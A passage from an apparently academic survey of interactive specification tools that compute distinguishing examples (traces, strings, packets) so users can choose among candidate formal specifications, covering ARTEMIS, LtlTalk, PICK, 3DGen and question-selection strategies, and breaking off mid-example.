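No algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars, the usual notation for programming language syntax, whether they accept the same strings. Equivalence of arbitrary programs is also undecidable, and other comparisons are decidable but too slow to be useful. The usual substitute is differential testing, which runs both candidates on many inputs and keeps any on which they disagree. An example found this way is as good as one from a solver, but finding none doesn't prove that the candidates are equivalent. Monty's tests of Java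 assertions have the same limitation.

Fakhoury and colleagues also use the term "differential testing", but for their exact Z3 query. Their experiment shows how much ordinary tests can miss. GPT-4 agents read the published standards for 20 network protocols and made five attempts to specify each packet format. An attempt succeeded if the specification correctly classified every packet in a test set. The sets combined real packets with up to 200 packets the tool had generated from a preliminary candidate.

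The labels came from Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, rather than from a person. For 11 protocols, Wireshark did not enforce some of the standard's constraints, so two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand.

Eight protocols had more than one successful candidate. Z3 compared every pair of candidates for each protocol and found differences in meaning in seven of the eight.

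| Protocol | Successful candidates | Different meanings | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDP | 5 | 2 | optional data at the end |
| IPv4 | 2 | 2 | permitted values of the flags |
| VXLAN | 2 | 1 | nowhere |
| DHCP | 2 | 2 | length of the options, values of the flags |
| ARP | 3 | 2 | extra data at the end |
| NTP | 3 | 3 | limits on three fields |
| IGMP | 5 | 3 | optional extra fields |
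| TCP | 2 | 2 | limits on the options |

Altogether, 24 candidates had 17 different meanings, although each had passed every test for its protocol. One candidate for ARP, which matches network addresses to hardware addresses, wrongly allowed extra data after the header. It passed because no test packet labelled "reject" contained such data. For IPv4, one candidate restricted the flags to three values, as the standard does, and the other allowed any value. No test contained a forbidden value. Such gaps may arise because the tests come from preliminary candidates, so a constraint missing from a preliminary candidate can go untested.

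The researchers also compared 3DGen's specifications with seven that experts had written by hand. Z3 proved the pairs for IPv6 and Ethernet equivalent. For UDP, ICMP and VXLAN, the distinguishing packets exposed errors in the experts' specifications, which their maintainers then corrected. For TCP and IPv4, 3DGen's specifications lacked constraints that the experts' had. When the researchers generated new tests from the experts' IPv4 specification, 3DGen produced two specifications equivalent to it. An independently written specification can therefore expose mistakes that all the other candidates share.

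### Examples written by language models

Computed examples can look artificial. PICK's examples for Unix file paths include `//`, which few people would think of as a path. A language model might generate a more recognisable one, such as `/home/anna/notes.txt`, so PICK prompts the model for some interesting examples and adds them to the ones it computes.

A model can't reliably predict which candidates will accept an example, so a tool must run every candidate on each suggested example. This takes little time, since matching a string against a pattern is much easier than searching for a string that separates two patterns. PICK runs all the candidates on every example the user classifies, wherever the example came from.

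Natural examples often fail to separate candidates. The two patterns for 24-hour times, which differ over the leading zero, both accept 14:30. Among valid times with two-digit hours, they disagree only on those from 00:00 to 09:59, which is 10 hours out of 24, so a time picked at random from this set has a 42% chance of separating them. The chance is much lower when candidates differ only on a rare boundary case, such as 29 February.

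Cunha and Macedo report a similar weakness in their companion work, where a language model writes test cases from the requirement alone. The tests sometimes leave more than one candidate specification, so Cunha and Macedo recommend computing further examples to separate them. Fakhoury and colleagues likewise argue that TiCoder, an earlier tool in which a language model writes tests for the user to check, cannot be as exhaustive as a symbolic method.

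Examples on which the candidates agree can still be worth showing. In the date problem from the previous section, a solver looking for disagreements would never return 25-12-2026, but a model asked for a typical date might. The user's answer would then expose the mistake that both candidates share.

### Running times

Mendoza and colleagues timed ARTEMIS and LtlTalk's pairwise method on the same laptop, using the same sets of candidates and the same two model checkers. The times are in seconds.

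| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LtlTalk | 7.08 | 27.22 | 0.08 | 273.27 |
| ARTEMIS | 18.89 | 121.76 | 0.36 | 2,437.30 |

It is unclear whether each time is for one trace or for all the traces of one requirement. ARTEMIS's standard deviation suggests single traces, because if there were only one time for each of the 218 requirements, a time of 2,437 seconds would by itself push the standard deviation above 160.

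ARTEMIS is slower because it searches for a trace that about half the remaining candidates accept, rather than one that separates a single pair. This reduces the number of questions. It divides the candidates into groups of up to ten and tries combinations of verdicts within each group. A group of ten has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations. Smaller groups would shorten the search but could lead to more questions. Searches took 19 seconds on average, which is tolerable for someone formalising a safety requirement, but the longest took over 40 minutes.

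LtlTalk itself was much quicker in Gavran and colleagues' 2020 experiments, taking less than a second on average to generate a distinguishing example, though it had only five candidates to separate. Users waited an average of 9.6 seconds per task in total, mostly before the first question, while the tool prepared the query that generates the candidates. Gavran and colleagues also tried building the search for distinguishing examples into that query to remove the wait between questions. The average wait for the candidates rose to 70 seconds, and the solver hit its two-minute limit ten times.

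Larger scopes also slow Alloy down. With 16 candidates per problem and a 60-second limit, Cunha and Macedo's faster algorithm solved every problem at scopes 3 to 6 and all but one at scope 7. Increasing the scope took more time without reducing the number of test cases.

PICK limits the search for each set of examples to about one second, then continues the user's session even if it hasn't found the ideal example.

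## Deciding which examples to ask about

Two candidates usually disagree on many examples, and when there are more than two candidates, the choice of example matters. Suppose there are eight candidates for the light panel. The first requires the blue light to come on by the first state, the second by the second state, and so on up to the eighth. If the user is shown a trace in which blue first comes on in the eighth state, only the last candidate accepts it, so rejecting the trace still leaves seven candidates. If blue first comes on in the fifth state, four candidates accept the trace and four reject it. Either answer then eliminates four candidates, and two more questions that each halve the remaining set leave one.

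### Limits on the number of examples

Cunha and Macedo call a set of examples "narrowing" if every two candidates disagree on at least one example in the set. They prove that for N candidates, no two of them equivalent, the smallest narrowing set has between log<sub>2</sub> N and N − 1 examples.

Each example has two possible verdicts, so k examples have 2<sup>k</sup> possible patterns of verdicts. The examples can't distinguish two candidates with the same pattern, so there must be at least as many patterns as candidates. Eight candidates therefore need at least three examples, and 28 need at least five.

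At most N − 1 examples are needed to tell N candidates apart if no two are equivalent. In any group of two or more candidates, there is an example that some accept and others reject, and it splits the group. The candidates start as one group and each split adds one more, so it takes N − 1 splits to separate them all. Fewer examples may be enough, because the same example can split several groups.

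Some sets of candidates reach these limits. The four repairs of the building specification need only two instances, which is log<sub>2</sub> 4. The eight deadlines for the blue light need seven traces. Each trace separates the deadlines it meets from those it misses, so it distinguishes only one of the seven pairs of neighbouring deadlines.

However, a very small set of examples can hide the fact that none of the candidates is right. With four candidates and two examples, each of the four possible answer patterns matches exactly one candidate, so the labels always select one, even if the building's manager wants a fifth policy. With a larger set, some patterns match no candidate, and getting one of these shows that the right policy is missing. For instance, with 28 candidates and 14 examples, only 28 of the 16,384 possible patterns match a candidate.

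### Two ways to compute a suite

Cunha and Macedo illustrate their algorithms with four formulas over two variables. There are only four possible examples:

| Example | `a` | `b` | `a or b` | `not b` | `a` | `if a then b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| 2 | false | true | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| 3 | true | false | accept | accept | accept | reject |
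| 4 | true | true | accept | reject | accept | accept |

Their faster algorithm follows the proof of the upper limit. It uses a SAT solver to find any example that some formulas accept and others reject. If the solver returns example 1, the formulas split into {`not b`, `if a then b`} and {`a or b`, `a`}. To split the second group, the algorithm calls the solver again and gets example 2, the only example that separates `a or b` from `a`. Before calling the solver for the other group, it checks the examples it already has. Example 2 splits that group too, so the suite is complete with two examples.

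The number of examples in the suite depends on which ones the solver happens to return. If it had returned example 3 first, that example would have separated only `if a then b` from the rest, and the suite would have needed three examples. Of the six possible pairs, only examples 1 and 2 together separate all four formulas.

The optimal algorithm finds that pair directly with partial MaxSAT. A partial MaxSAT solver satisfies all of its hard constraints and as many of its soft constraints as it can. The algorithm creates N − 1 blank examples, which is always enough, and gives each one a switch that includes it in the suite. The hard constraints require every two candidates to disagree on at least one included example. Each soft constraint is satisfied when a switch is off. The solver fills in the examples and turns off as many switches as possible, which gives the smallest suite. For the four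 formulas, the algorithm uses three blank examples and 21 Boolean variables, and the solver can turn off one of the three switches.

The Alloy experiment tested both algorithms on 28 requirements for a photo-sharing network, a production line and a train station. For each requirement, the candidates were the correct specification and the students' most frequent wrong answers, so the differences between them reflected real mistakes.

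The faster algorithm finished every problem, and its running time grew roughly with the square of the number of candidates. The optimal algorithm's time grew with the cube, and it solved fewer problems within the time limit as the candidate sets grew. For one requirement, it never finished, even with four candidates.

The faster algorithm's suites tended to be twice as large as the optimal ones. This ratio is uncertain for large sets, because each algorithm's average includes only the problems it finished, and the optimal algorithm may have finished mainly those that needed few examples. With 28 candidates, the faster algorithm's median suite had 14 examples, between the theoretical limits of 5 and 27. Cunha and Macedo believe that classifying 14 instances is much easier than reading 28 specifications. This is plausible, but their experiment involved no users.

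A much faster optimal method is unlikely. Even with a complete list of possible examples, choosing the smallest subset that separates all the candidates is NP-hard (the "minimum test set" problem), so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Compiling the list would also be hard, since N candidates can have up to 2<sup>N</sup> different patterns of verdicts.

### One sitting or several rounds

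With a suite computed in advance, an expert such as the building's manager can label every example in one sitting, without waiting for a solver between questions. But this can require more labels, because a prepared suite has to cover every answer the expert might give, whereas a tool that asks one question at a time can skip examples that earlier answers have made irrelevant. For the eight deadlines, a prepared suite needs seven traces, but three questions are enough if each depends on the earlier answers. With a thousand deadlines, the numbers would be 999 and 10. For the four formulas in the table, both methods need two examples.

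Some of the additional labels in a prepared suite can reveal that no candidate fits or that the expert has made a mistake. But choosing questions one at a time usually works better if an engineer can sit beside the expert or the expert can use the tool alone.

### Comparing the two likeliest candidates

LtlTalk chooses each question by comparing only two candidates. Its solver finds candidates in order of preference, starting with short formulas and those that share words with the user's sentence. The tool then shows the user a trace that satisfies only one of the top two. The user's answer removes one of them, along with any other candidate that is wrong about that trace. In the worst case, each answer removes only one candidate, so the user has to answer N − 1 questions to choose among N candidates.

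Gavran and colleagues tested this on ten robot tasks, with five runs per task and five candidates per run. LtlTalk asked 2.4 questions on average, which leaves little room for improvement. If the five candidates all have different meanings and are equally likely to be correct, the best possible strategy needs two questions to identify any of three candidates and three questions to identify either of the other two, which also averages 2.4. LtlTalk sometimes proposes equivalent formulas, so the true minimum may have been a little lower.

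The intended formula was at the top of the list in 15 of the 50 runs, but questions led LtlTalk to it in 38. That is the most that questions can achieve, because the formula was among the five candidates in only those 38 runs. Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose formulas exceeded the size limit. In one of these tasks, getting an item from each of two places, the tool asked three questions on average and then returned a wrong formula.

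LtlTalk also obtains labels without asking for them. It assumes that users stop a demonstration as soon as the task is complete, so it treats every version of the demonstration cut off before the end as a rejected trace. It also assumes that they pick up no more items than necessary. Without the assumption about stopping, successful runs fell from 38 to 16. But if a user lets the robot keep moving after finishing the task, this assumption will cause the tool to exclude the right formula before the first question.

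A second demonstration can also substitute for questions. With it, the intended formula ranked first in 22 runs instead of 15, but the user had to do more work.

### Splitting the candidates in half

ARTEMIS looks for a trace that splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. Its exact rule is:

maximise min(number that accept, number that reject)

A trace's score is the number of candidates that the less helpful answer would remove. With ten candidates, a trace that five accept scores 5, and a trace that nine accept scores 1.

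Cunha and Macedo point out that if a tool cuts the list of candidates down the middle and asks the solver for an example that only one half accepts, no such example may exist. This happens with the four formulas in the table when `a or b` and `not b` are in one half and `a` and `if a then b` are in the other, because every example satisfies at least one formula in each half. Example 1 does split the formulas evenly, but it puts `not b` with `if a then b`, so a tool has to search for the halves as well as the example.

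ARTEMIS shortens this search by checking in advance which candidates imply others and which pairs no trace can satisfy together. If nine candidates form a chain, each accepting everything the previous one accepts, only 10 of the 512 combinations of verdicts are possible. When ARTEMIS divides the candidates into groups, it puts those with many such relationships together so that the relationships rule out as many combinations as possible. It also makes sure that a single trace can produce the chosen verdicts in all the groups at once.

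Mendoza and colleagues illustrate the method with the nine translations of the autopilot's response. In their example, the user reaches the translation "at next point" after answering three questions, whereas comparing translations in pairs could take eight.

Three questions can't be enough for all nine translations, however, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible patterns. The most even first split is five and four. If the most even split is available at every step, seven of the translations take three questions and the other two take four.

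ARTEMIS asks about each part of a requirement separately, using traces simplified to show only that part. For the autopilot, this doesn't increase the number of questions needed in the worst case. One question separates the two translations of the trigger and up to four separate the nine responses, for a total of at most five. The parts combine into 18 full candidates, and separating those directly would also take at least five questions in the worst case.

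### When no even split exists

Mendoza and colleagues argue that the number of questions will nearly always grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, N. When N is large, almost all of the 2<sup>N</sup> possible combinations of verdicts on a trace are split about evenly, just as almost all long series of coin tosses contain about half heads. Most conceivable sets of candidates therefore have some trace that divides them almost in half.

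This argument is weak because real candidates are attempts to translate the same sentence, not a random selection from all conceivable sets, and their differences often follow a pattern. Suppose each of the eight candidates for the blue light requires it to first come on in a different state, from the first to the eighth. No trace satisfies two of them, so a "reject" removes only one candidate, and the user may have to answer seven questions. Mendoza and colleagues acknowledge this exception. A better tool would ask the user in this case when the light should first come on.

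A comparison of ARTEMIS with LtlTalk's pairwise method, on sets of up to about 1,000 candidates, gives more direct evidence. A simulated user labelled the traces according to a specification that an expert had found plausible. The maximum number of traces needed for any requirement was 11 with ARTEMIS and 93 with the pairwise method. On average, the pairwise method needed 1.74 times as many traces as ARTEMIS. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it needed 2.52 times as many, and in the best case for ARTEMIS, 10.83 times as many.

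Eleven questions is close to the minimum for the largest sets, since separating 1,000 candidates takes at least ten in the worst case. The pairwise method did much better than its worst case. A trace that separates two of several hundred candidates usually separates many of the others too.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from balance, because ARTEMIS, unlike the pairwise method, also divides each requirement into parts, and the comparison tested both changes together. In the simulation, the user also always answered correctly and every trace was equally easy. The results therefore measure the number of questions but not how hard each one is, and both matter to a real user.

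### Giving likelier candidates more weight

Counting candidates treats them all as equally likely, but a tool often has information about which one the user wants. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives every candidate program a probability of being the intended one and chooses questions by a rule called minimax branch. For each possible answer to a question, the tool adds up the probabilities of the programs that would remain. It then asks the question whose largest sum is smallest. When the programs are equally likely and the only answers are "accept" and "reject", this is the same as ARTEMIS's rule.

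In their setting, the user sees an input and supplies the right output, so a question can have more than two answers. One of their examples has nine programs that take two numbers, x and y. They include `0`, `x`, `y` and several programs such as `if x ≤ y then x else y`. For the input x = −1, y = 1, one program returns 0, four return −1 and four return 1, so any answer excludes at least five of the nine. A tool that asked only about inputs with x = 0 and y ≥ 0 would never finish if the user wanted `if x ≤ y then x else y`, because that program and `0` both return 0 on all such inputs.

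Expected information gain is another common rule. It measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is right. If the candidates that accept an example have a total probability of p, and the user answers correctly, the gain in bits is:

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

An example's information gain is one bit at p = 1/2, 0.81 bits at p = 1/4, and 0.47 bits at p = 1/10. It falls steadily and symmetrically as p moves away from 1/2, so information gain and minimax branch always rank examples the same way for accept-or-reject questions.

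Minimax branch and information gain can select different questions when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose one question divides 100 equally likely programs into groups of 50, 25 and 25, and another divides them into groups of 48, 48 and 4. Minimax branch selects the second question because its largest group is smaller. Information gain is higher for the first, at 1.5 bits against 1.2, because it has a 50% chance of leaving only 25 programs, while the second has a 96% chance of leaving 48.

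### Three candidates for the light panel

Probabilities matter even with the three formulas from the first section: A is `G(r → F b)`, B is `r → F b` and C is `G(X r → (X b ∨ F b))`. Two traces from that section separate them. In a third possible trace, the panel shows blue, then red, then nothing for ever. A rejects this trace because no blue light follows the red one. B accepts it because red is off in the first state. C accepts it because the blue light just before the red one satisfies `F b`.

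| Trace | A | B | C | One answer leaves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, then red, then dark for ever | reject | accept | accept | A |
| All dark, then red, then dark for ever | reject | accept | reject | B |
| Red, then dark for ever | reject | reject | accept | C |

Because B and C accept everything that A accepts, these are the only three patterns a distinguishing example can have. Each splits the candidates two to one, so a rule that only counts candidates rates all three patterns equally.

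Suppose the tool gives A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. If it starts with the trace that shows blue and then red, a "reject" leaves only A and ends the session. An "accept" leaves B and C, which the dark-then-red trace can separate. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 questions. Starting with the trace that isolates B would take 1.7 questions on average, and starting with the one that isolates C would take 1.9. A suite prepared in advance would always take two.

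The probabilities might come from how often a language model proposes each meaning. If the model proposes a wrong meaning most often, the tool will ask more questions than necessary, but correct answers will still eliminate that meaning as long as the tool continues until only one is left. Using probabilities can also reduce the average number of questions while increasing the maximum. With the eight deadlines, suppose the first has a probability of 50% and the others share the rest equally. Starting with a question that separates the first deadline from the others reduces the average from 3 questions to about 2.4, but some of the other deadlines then take four.

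### How good a one-step rule can be

All of these rules look only one question ahead. Ji and colleagues prove that finding the strategy with the lowest average number of questions is NP-hard, so tools have to approximate it. With minimax branch, the average is guaranteed to exceed the optimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of programs. For information gain, *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (2022) cites a result by Pu and colleagues that choosing examples one by one is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as good as choosing the best set at once.

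Using probabilities to choose questions doesn't always help in practice. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) compares three ways of choosing a question when the candidate programs contain neural networks: by the worst-case number of programs eliminated, by the expected number according to the networks' confidence scores, and at random. The worst-case rule gave the best trade-off between the number of rounds and computing time. Random choice takes almost no computing time, so it is a sensible fallback when searching for a better question would keep the user waiting.

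### Choosing questions for very large sets

Even the nine small programs have too many possible questions to list. Two 32-bit inputs allow 2<sup>64</sup> questions, each with up to 2<sup>32</sup> answers. Ji and colleagues' tool, SampleSy, instead draws a small random sample of the remaining programs and uses an SMT solver to find the question that splits the sample best. Larger samples make a poor question much less likely. SampleSy draws new samples while the user is thinking and limits the sample size so that the next question appears within two seconds.

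In tests on 166 problems, with a simulator answering the questions, random questioning needed 38.5% more questions than SampleSy for program repair and 13.9% more for text manipulation. These savings are useful but modest compared with the difference between 93 and 11. Random questioning is a strong baseline because many random questions split the candidates fairly well. SampleSy still needed as many as 18 questions on some problems.

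*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* uses a simpler approach to handle sets of up to 5.1 million formulas. The learner keeps one formula as its current hypothesis and compares it with rivals. In one version, it finds a short trace for each rival that separates it from the hypothesis, then counts how many of the remaining formulas accept that trace. It starts with the rival whose trace splits those formulas most evenly. This combines LtlTalk's comparison of pairs with ARTEMIS's preference for even splits, without a separate search for the best trace.

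The learner began with ten randomly generated traces and their labels. It then needed an average of 6.2 questions to identify the target when any trace was allowed, and 2.5 in simulated environments such as a taxi world, where fewer traces are possible. The targets in the environments were also shorter on average, which probably explains some of the difference. Again, a program stood in for the user.

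The learner can replace some of these labels by asking questions in natural language, such as whether something required is missing. In one run, a robot had to follow every pickup with a delivery before the next pickup. The simulated user answered that the object should be delivered after a pickup, and this hint reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16. Across the experiments, correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

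### When to stop asking

The safest rule is to keep asking until no example separates any of the remaining candidates. If the intended property is among the candidates and every answer is correct, the tool must then return that property or an equivalent formula. Checking that no such example remains can take a long time when the candidate set is very large. The learner for temporal specifications has a faster setting that compares the hypothesis with only three other candidates and stops if none of them leads to a question. This setting loses the guarantee because the right formula may not be among the candidates it checks.

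Ji and colleagues' second tool, EpsSy, stops early more carefully. It picks one program to recommend and asks questions designed to refute it. For each question, it chooses an input on which at least half of the sampled programs that differ from the recommendation disagree with it. A wrong recommendation has at most about an even chance of surviving each question, and roughly a 3% chance of surviving five. EpsSy also stops if almost all the programs in its sample are equivalent.

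Random questioning needed 54.4% more questions than EpsSy for program repair and 35.0% more for manipulating text, and EpsSy returned a wrong program only 0.60% of the time. However, its guarantee depends on the probabilities being right. If the tool assigns a very low probability to the intended program, its samples will rarely include that program or others like it, and it may stop before asking the question whose answer would have refuted its recommendation.

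## Presenting an example so that a person can judge it

Labels are only useful if the people giving them understand the examples. Tools have people label examples because formulas are hard to read, but people can misread a trace too, and a trace may leave out something they need to know. Research on how people use LTL helps separate errors about formulas from errors about examples.

### What people misread

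The research for *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning that included a short introduction to LTL. The introduction contained a mistake, which neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed. The researchers then tested three skills: writing a formula for an English sentence, explaining a formula in English, and deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula.

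Most of the questions came from a preliminary round with 90 students. Three groups then answered some of them: 57 students on a logic course in 2021, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud.

| Errors in each task | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explaining a formula | 23% | 15% | 24% |
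| Judging a trace against a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The figures for judging traces include only answers that revealed a particular misconception, so the true error rates may be higher. Even so, judging traces seems to have been the easiest task for all three groups.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G ("always"), but some people mistakenly added one when explaining formulas. Four of the 11 students read `r → X X X r` as a rule about every moment, although it requires only that if red is on in the first state, it is also on in the fourth.

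Nearly half of the misconceptions about traces (40 of 82) concerned the operator U. The formula `r U g` requires green to come on eventually, but people who forget this accept a trace in which red stays on forever. In another 11 answers, people assumed that red has to go off when green comes on.

These are still errors in understanding formulas, because the participants compared each trace with a formula. Someone who labels a trace for ARTEMIS compares it with what they want the system to do, so they don't need to know what U means. A misconception about U therefore can't cause a wrong label unless the tool also displays the candidates.

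Two other problems in the study could affect labels. In 13 answers, the trace notation confused students in the 2021 group. The English sentences were also ambiguous. For "Blue will turn on", some students wrote a formula that requires the blue light to be off at first, which Greenman and colleagues considered a reasonable reading. Someone who reads the sentence that way will reject a trace in which blue is on from the start, and the label will correctly reflect their reading.

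Writing formulas is hard enough to justify the effort of presenting examples well. Prasad and colleagues counted the correct formulas in the published data for three of the requirements. In the 2022 study, people trained in LTL had written 104 of 240 correctly. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a 2024 study by Greenman, Prasad and others, 59 of 134 were correct.

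### Short examples with few variables

A simple example can be enough to distinguish complicated specifications. Prasad and colleagues point out that an access request has the same few fields however long the policy is, and that a short date can distinguish two very long regular expressions. In their LTL problems, traces of two or three states can distinguish even the longer formulas. Database queries are harder, because a result makes sense only alongside the tables it came from.

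The number of variables is a bigger problem than the number of states when a requirement mentions many conditions. The autopilot requirement has five variables: whether the autopilot is on standby, whether the system is supported, whether it has failed, whether a sensor limit has been exceeded, and whether the autopilot pulls up. A trace with three states contains 15 values. If the only doubt is when the aircraft should pull up, 12 of those values are a distraction.

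### Asking about one part of a requirement

ARTEMIS removes such distractions by asking about one part of the requirement at a time. It arranges the parts in what Mendoza and colleagues call a decomposition tree, in which each part contains a placeholder for the next:

- A, the scope: `while !standby & support & !fail, B`
- B, the trigger: `upon limit, C` or `whenever limit, C`
- C, the response: `immediately pullup`, `at next point pullup` or one of seven other readings

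In the original sentence, exceeding the limits shall "latch" a pull-up, but "latch" doesn't specify when the pull-up starts or how long it lasts. To settle this, ARTEMIS needs traces that show only `pullup`. But the response has no meaning in LTL on its own, because "at next point" depends on when the trigger occurs, and cutting a piece out of the full formula doesn't solve this.

ARTEMIS instead constructs a proxy, a formula that uses only the part's own variables and matches the full specification in some fixed circumstances. Mendoza and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified requirement that has no standby or support conditions. One full candidate is:

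`G((¬fail ∧ limit) → X pullup)`

Suppose the system never fails and the limit is exceeded only in the first state. The candidate with "at next point pullup" then requires only that the aircraft pull up in the second state, so its proxy is `X pullup`. The proxy for "immediately pullup" is `pullup`. A trace containing only the variable `pullup`, in which the aircraft pulls up only in the first state, distinguishes the two proxies.

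The proxies must meet a condition. Let i stand for a choice of all the surrounding parts and j for a candidate for the part in question. For every i, there must be a trace w<sub>i</sub> of the surrounding variables such that, for every j:

w<sub>i</sub> → (proxy<sub>j</sub> ↔ full specification<sub>i,j</sub>)

Each choice of scope and trigger needs one set of circumstances in which all the proxies for the response give the same verdicts as the full specifications. One answer can then eliminate many full candidates. If the user rejects a pull-up that happens only in the second state, then for every scope and trigger there is a complete trace that the "at next point" specification accepts and the user would reject, so ARTEMIS can discard "at next point" in combination with any of them.

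When ARTEMIS asks about the trigger, it can also replace the whole response with one symbol, so the trace shows only `limit` and that symbol. This works if there are traces on which every reading of the response gives the symbol the same truth value at every step. Otherwise, ARTEMIS shows the response's own variables.

ARTEMIS finds proxies by joining full specifications with "and" and checking whether the results meet the condition. It does this once for each structured language, not for each requirement. Preparing the proxies for all the FRETish templates took 134 seconds.

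In the simulated trials, ARTEMIS's traces had 1.40 times fewer variables on average than those from LtlTalk's pairwise method, and up to 6 times fewer. ARTEMIS's traces averaged 3.33 variables and were slightly longer, with 3.1 states compared with 2.61. Multiplying average variables by average states gives roughly 10 values per trace for ARTEMIS and 12 for the pairwise method. The typical saving is small, although it may matter a great deal for requirements with many conditions.

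Removing the context may also cause mistakes. The trace that shows a pull-up only in the second state is meant for a case where the limit was exceeded in the first. A user who wants an immediate pull-up, but imagines the limit being exceeded in the second state, will accept the trace and so eliminate "immediately", the reading they want. A caption saying when the limit was exceeded would prevent this, but would add a few words to read.

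ARTEMIS also stops asking about a part when all its remaining candidates have the same proxy. These candidates agree in the circumstances the proxy is based on, but they could still differ in others, such as when the limit is exceeded twice.

### Pictures and highlighting

Greenman and colleagues' 2021 survey showed traces as text, such as `{G,B}{R,G,B}`, which meant that the green and blue lights were on in the first state and all three lights were on in the second. The instructions explained that the last state repeated for ever, but the trace itself did not show this. For the researchers, the team replaced the text with pictures that had a coloured ring around the letter of each light that was on and arrows between the states. Prasad and colleagues also draw traces as pictures, with an arrow that shows which states repeat.

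Pictures remove the need to learn a text notation, but they don't seem to correct misunderstandings of LTL. The students in 2022 saw pictures and showed misconceptions in 14% of their answers, compared with 12% for the students who saw text. The comparison is rough because only 11 students took part in 2022, and their questions were about a toy-like robotic locomotive instead of a light panel. The researchers made far fewer errors with pictures, but they were also more experienced.

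A tool can also point out which parts of a trace matter. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues tested this at Bosch in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023). When a model checker finds that a design violates its specification, it returns a trace of the violation. Their tool highlights the states and variables responsible and adds a statement naming the components and requirements involved. Thirteen engineers familiar with formal methods answered questions about the model checker's raw output and later about the explained version. Most said the explanation helped them understand better and more quickly.

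This is evidence of what the engineers preferred, since the study had no control group and mainly measured their opinions. Highlighting is also riskier when a person has to label the example. The model checker's trace has already been shown to violate the specification, but when a tool has several candidates, the right one is still unknown. The tool can safely highlight where the candidates disagree, as long as it doesn't suggest which verdict is correct.

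### Contrasting pairs

PICK shows two examples at a time, and the user labels each one. A user who wants times with a leading zero may accept 9:30 when it is shown alone, because it looks like an ordinary time. The missing zero is hard to overlook when 9:30 is shown next to 09:30. PICK can also highlight the characters that differ between the two.

Prasad and colleagues base this on research in psychology. In 1955, Gibson and Gibson argued that people learn to make finer distinctions by comparing similar things side by side. Later work on "contrasting cases" found that close comparisons help people notice features they would otherwise miss, an effect that wine tastings also rely on.

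A pair of examples works best when they differ in only one feature. PICK chooses examples based on which candidates accept them, so it doesn't guarantee this. In the sample run for Unix file paths, the first pair is `/a/a` and `../a/`, which differ in both the dots at the start and the slash at the end. A user who accepts one and rejects the other may have either difference in mind.

A solver could look for closer pairs. On the light panel, it could show a trace in which red comes on and no blue light follows, next to one that differs only in that blue comes on one state later. The user can then see what the question is about. But a closer pair may eliminate fewer candidates. Prasad and colleagues tested PICK as a whole, so their results don't show how much the pairs contribute.

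### Negative examples

People tend to think of examples that fit a rule and forget about the ones that don't. Greenman and colleagues asked participants to explain this formula:

`G(r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r))`

One formula requires that whenever red is on, red is off in the next state and on again in the one after. Several participants wrote that red blinks forever, but the formula is also satisfied if red never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suspect a form of confirmation bias. They suggest that participants might have avoided the error if they had also had to give one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

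Prasad and colleagues cite *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (2022) by Dyer, Nelson and others as evidence that negative examples improve understanding. That study concerned model finders, tools such as Alloy's analyser that search for instances. PICK instead uses negative examples to help people classify examples accurately.

In a tool that collects labels, an example is negative only relative to a candidate specification. The tool can't mark the example as wrong in advance, because the user has to decide that. Where possible, though, it can choose pairs of examples in which each candidate accepts one and rejects the other. The user is then likely to see both an example that should be accepted and one that should be rejected.

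### Examples with a plain meaning

A string that is ideal for a solver can be useless to a person. Prasad and colleagues compare 10-10-2012 with 22-04-2012. The first might separate two regular expressions very well because of some other difference between them, but it doesn't show which field is the day, so people who write the day first and people who write the month first will both accept it. The second can only be 22 April, so it shows the order of the fields even if it separates fewer candidates.

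A solver may return examples with such coincidences unless the query excludes them. For dates, the tool could require one field to be greater than 12. For traces, it could require two lights that play different roles to come on at different times. PICK also lets users edit the examples it displays, so a user who sees 10-10-2012 can change it to 22-10-2012 and label that instead.

The shortest example isn't always the clearest. The empty string is the only string that distinguishes `a*` from `a+`, but it appears as a blank space unless the tool labels it. Short traces can also make people wonder whether something is missing. If a trace shows only a dark panel, the user may not realise that it depicts a valid case in which nothing happens.

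### An "unsure" answer

Sometimes the user understands an example but hasn't decided what should happen. Someone who asked for the countries of North America may have no opinion on whether Barbados belongs on the list. If the tool accepts only yes or no, the user has to guess, and the guess counts as much as a considered answer.

PICK therefore has an "unsure" button. Pressing it marks the example as seen without counting it for or against any candidate, and the user can return to the example later. Participants in Prasad and colleagues' studies used the button.

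A user may answer "unsure" because the picture is confusing or because the requirement is incomplete. A clearer example would help in the first case. In the second, someone has to decide what the requirement should be, and that person may not be the user. A tool should therefore ask the user which reason applies.

### Multiple-choice questions

A tool can describe a situation and ask the person what should happen, rather than ask for a label. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) do this in *Choose, Don't Label* with a tool called Socrates. Socrates chooses between candidate programs, but choosing between candidate specifications raises the same problem.

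In their opening example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo to show what she means. Several programs fit this example: blur everyone but Alice, blur everyone who isn't smiling, blur everyone who isn't blonde, or blur everyone but the leftmost person. Socrates then asks her to imagine a photo of three people:

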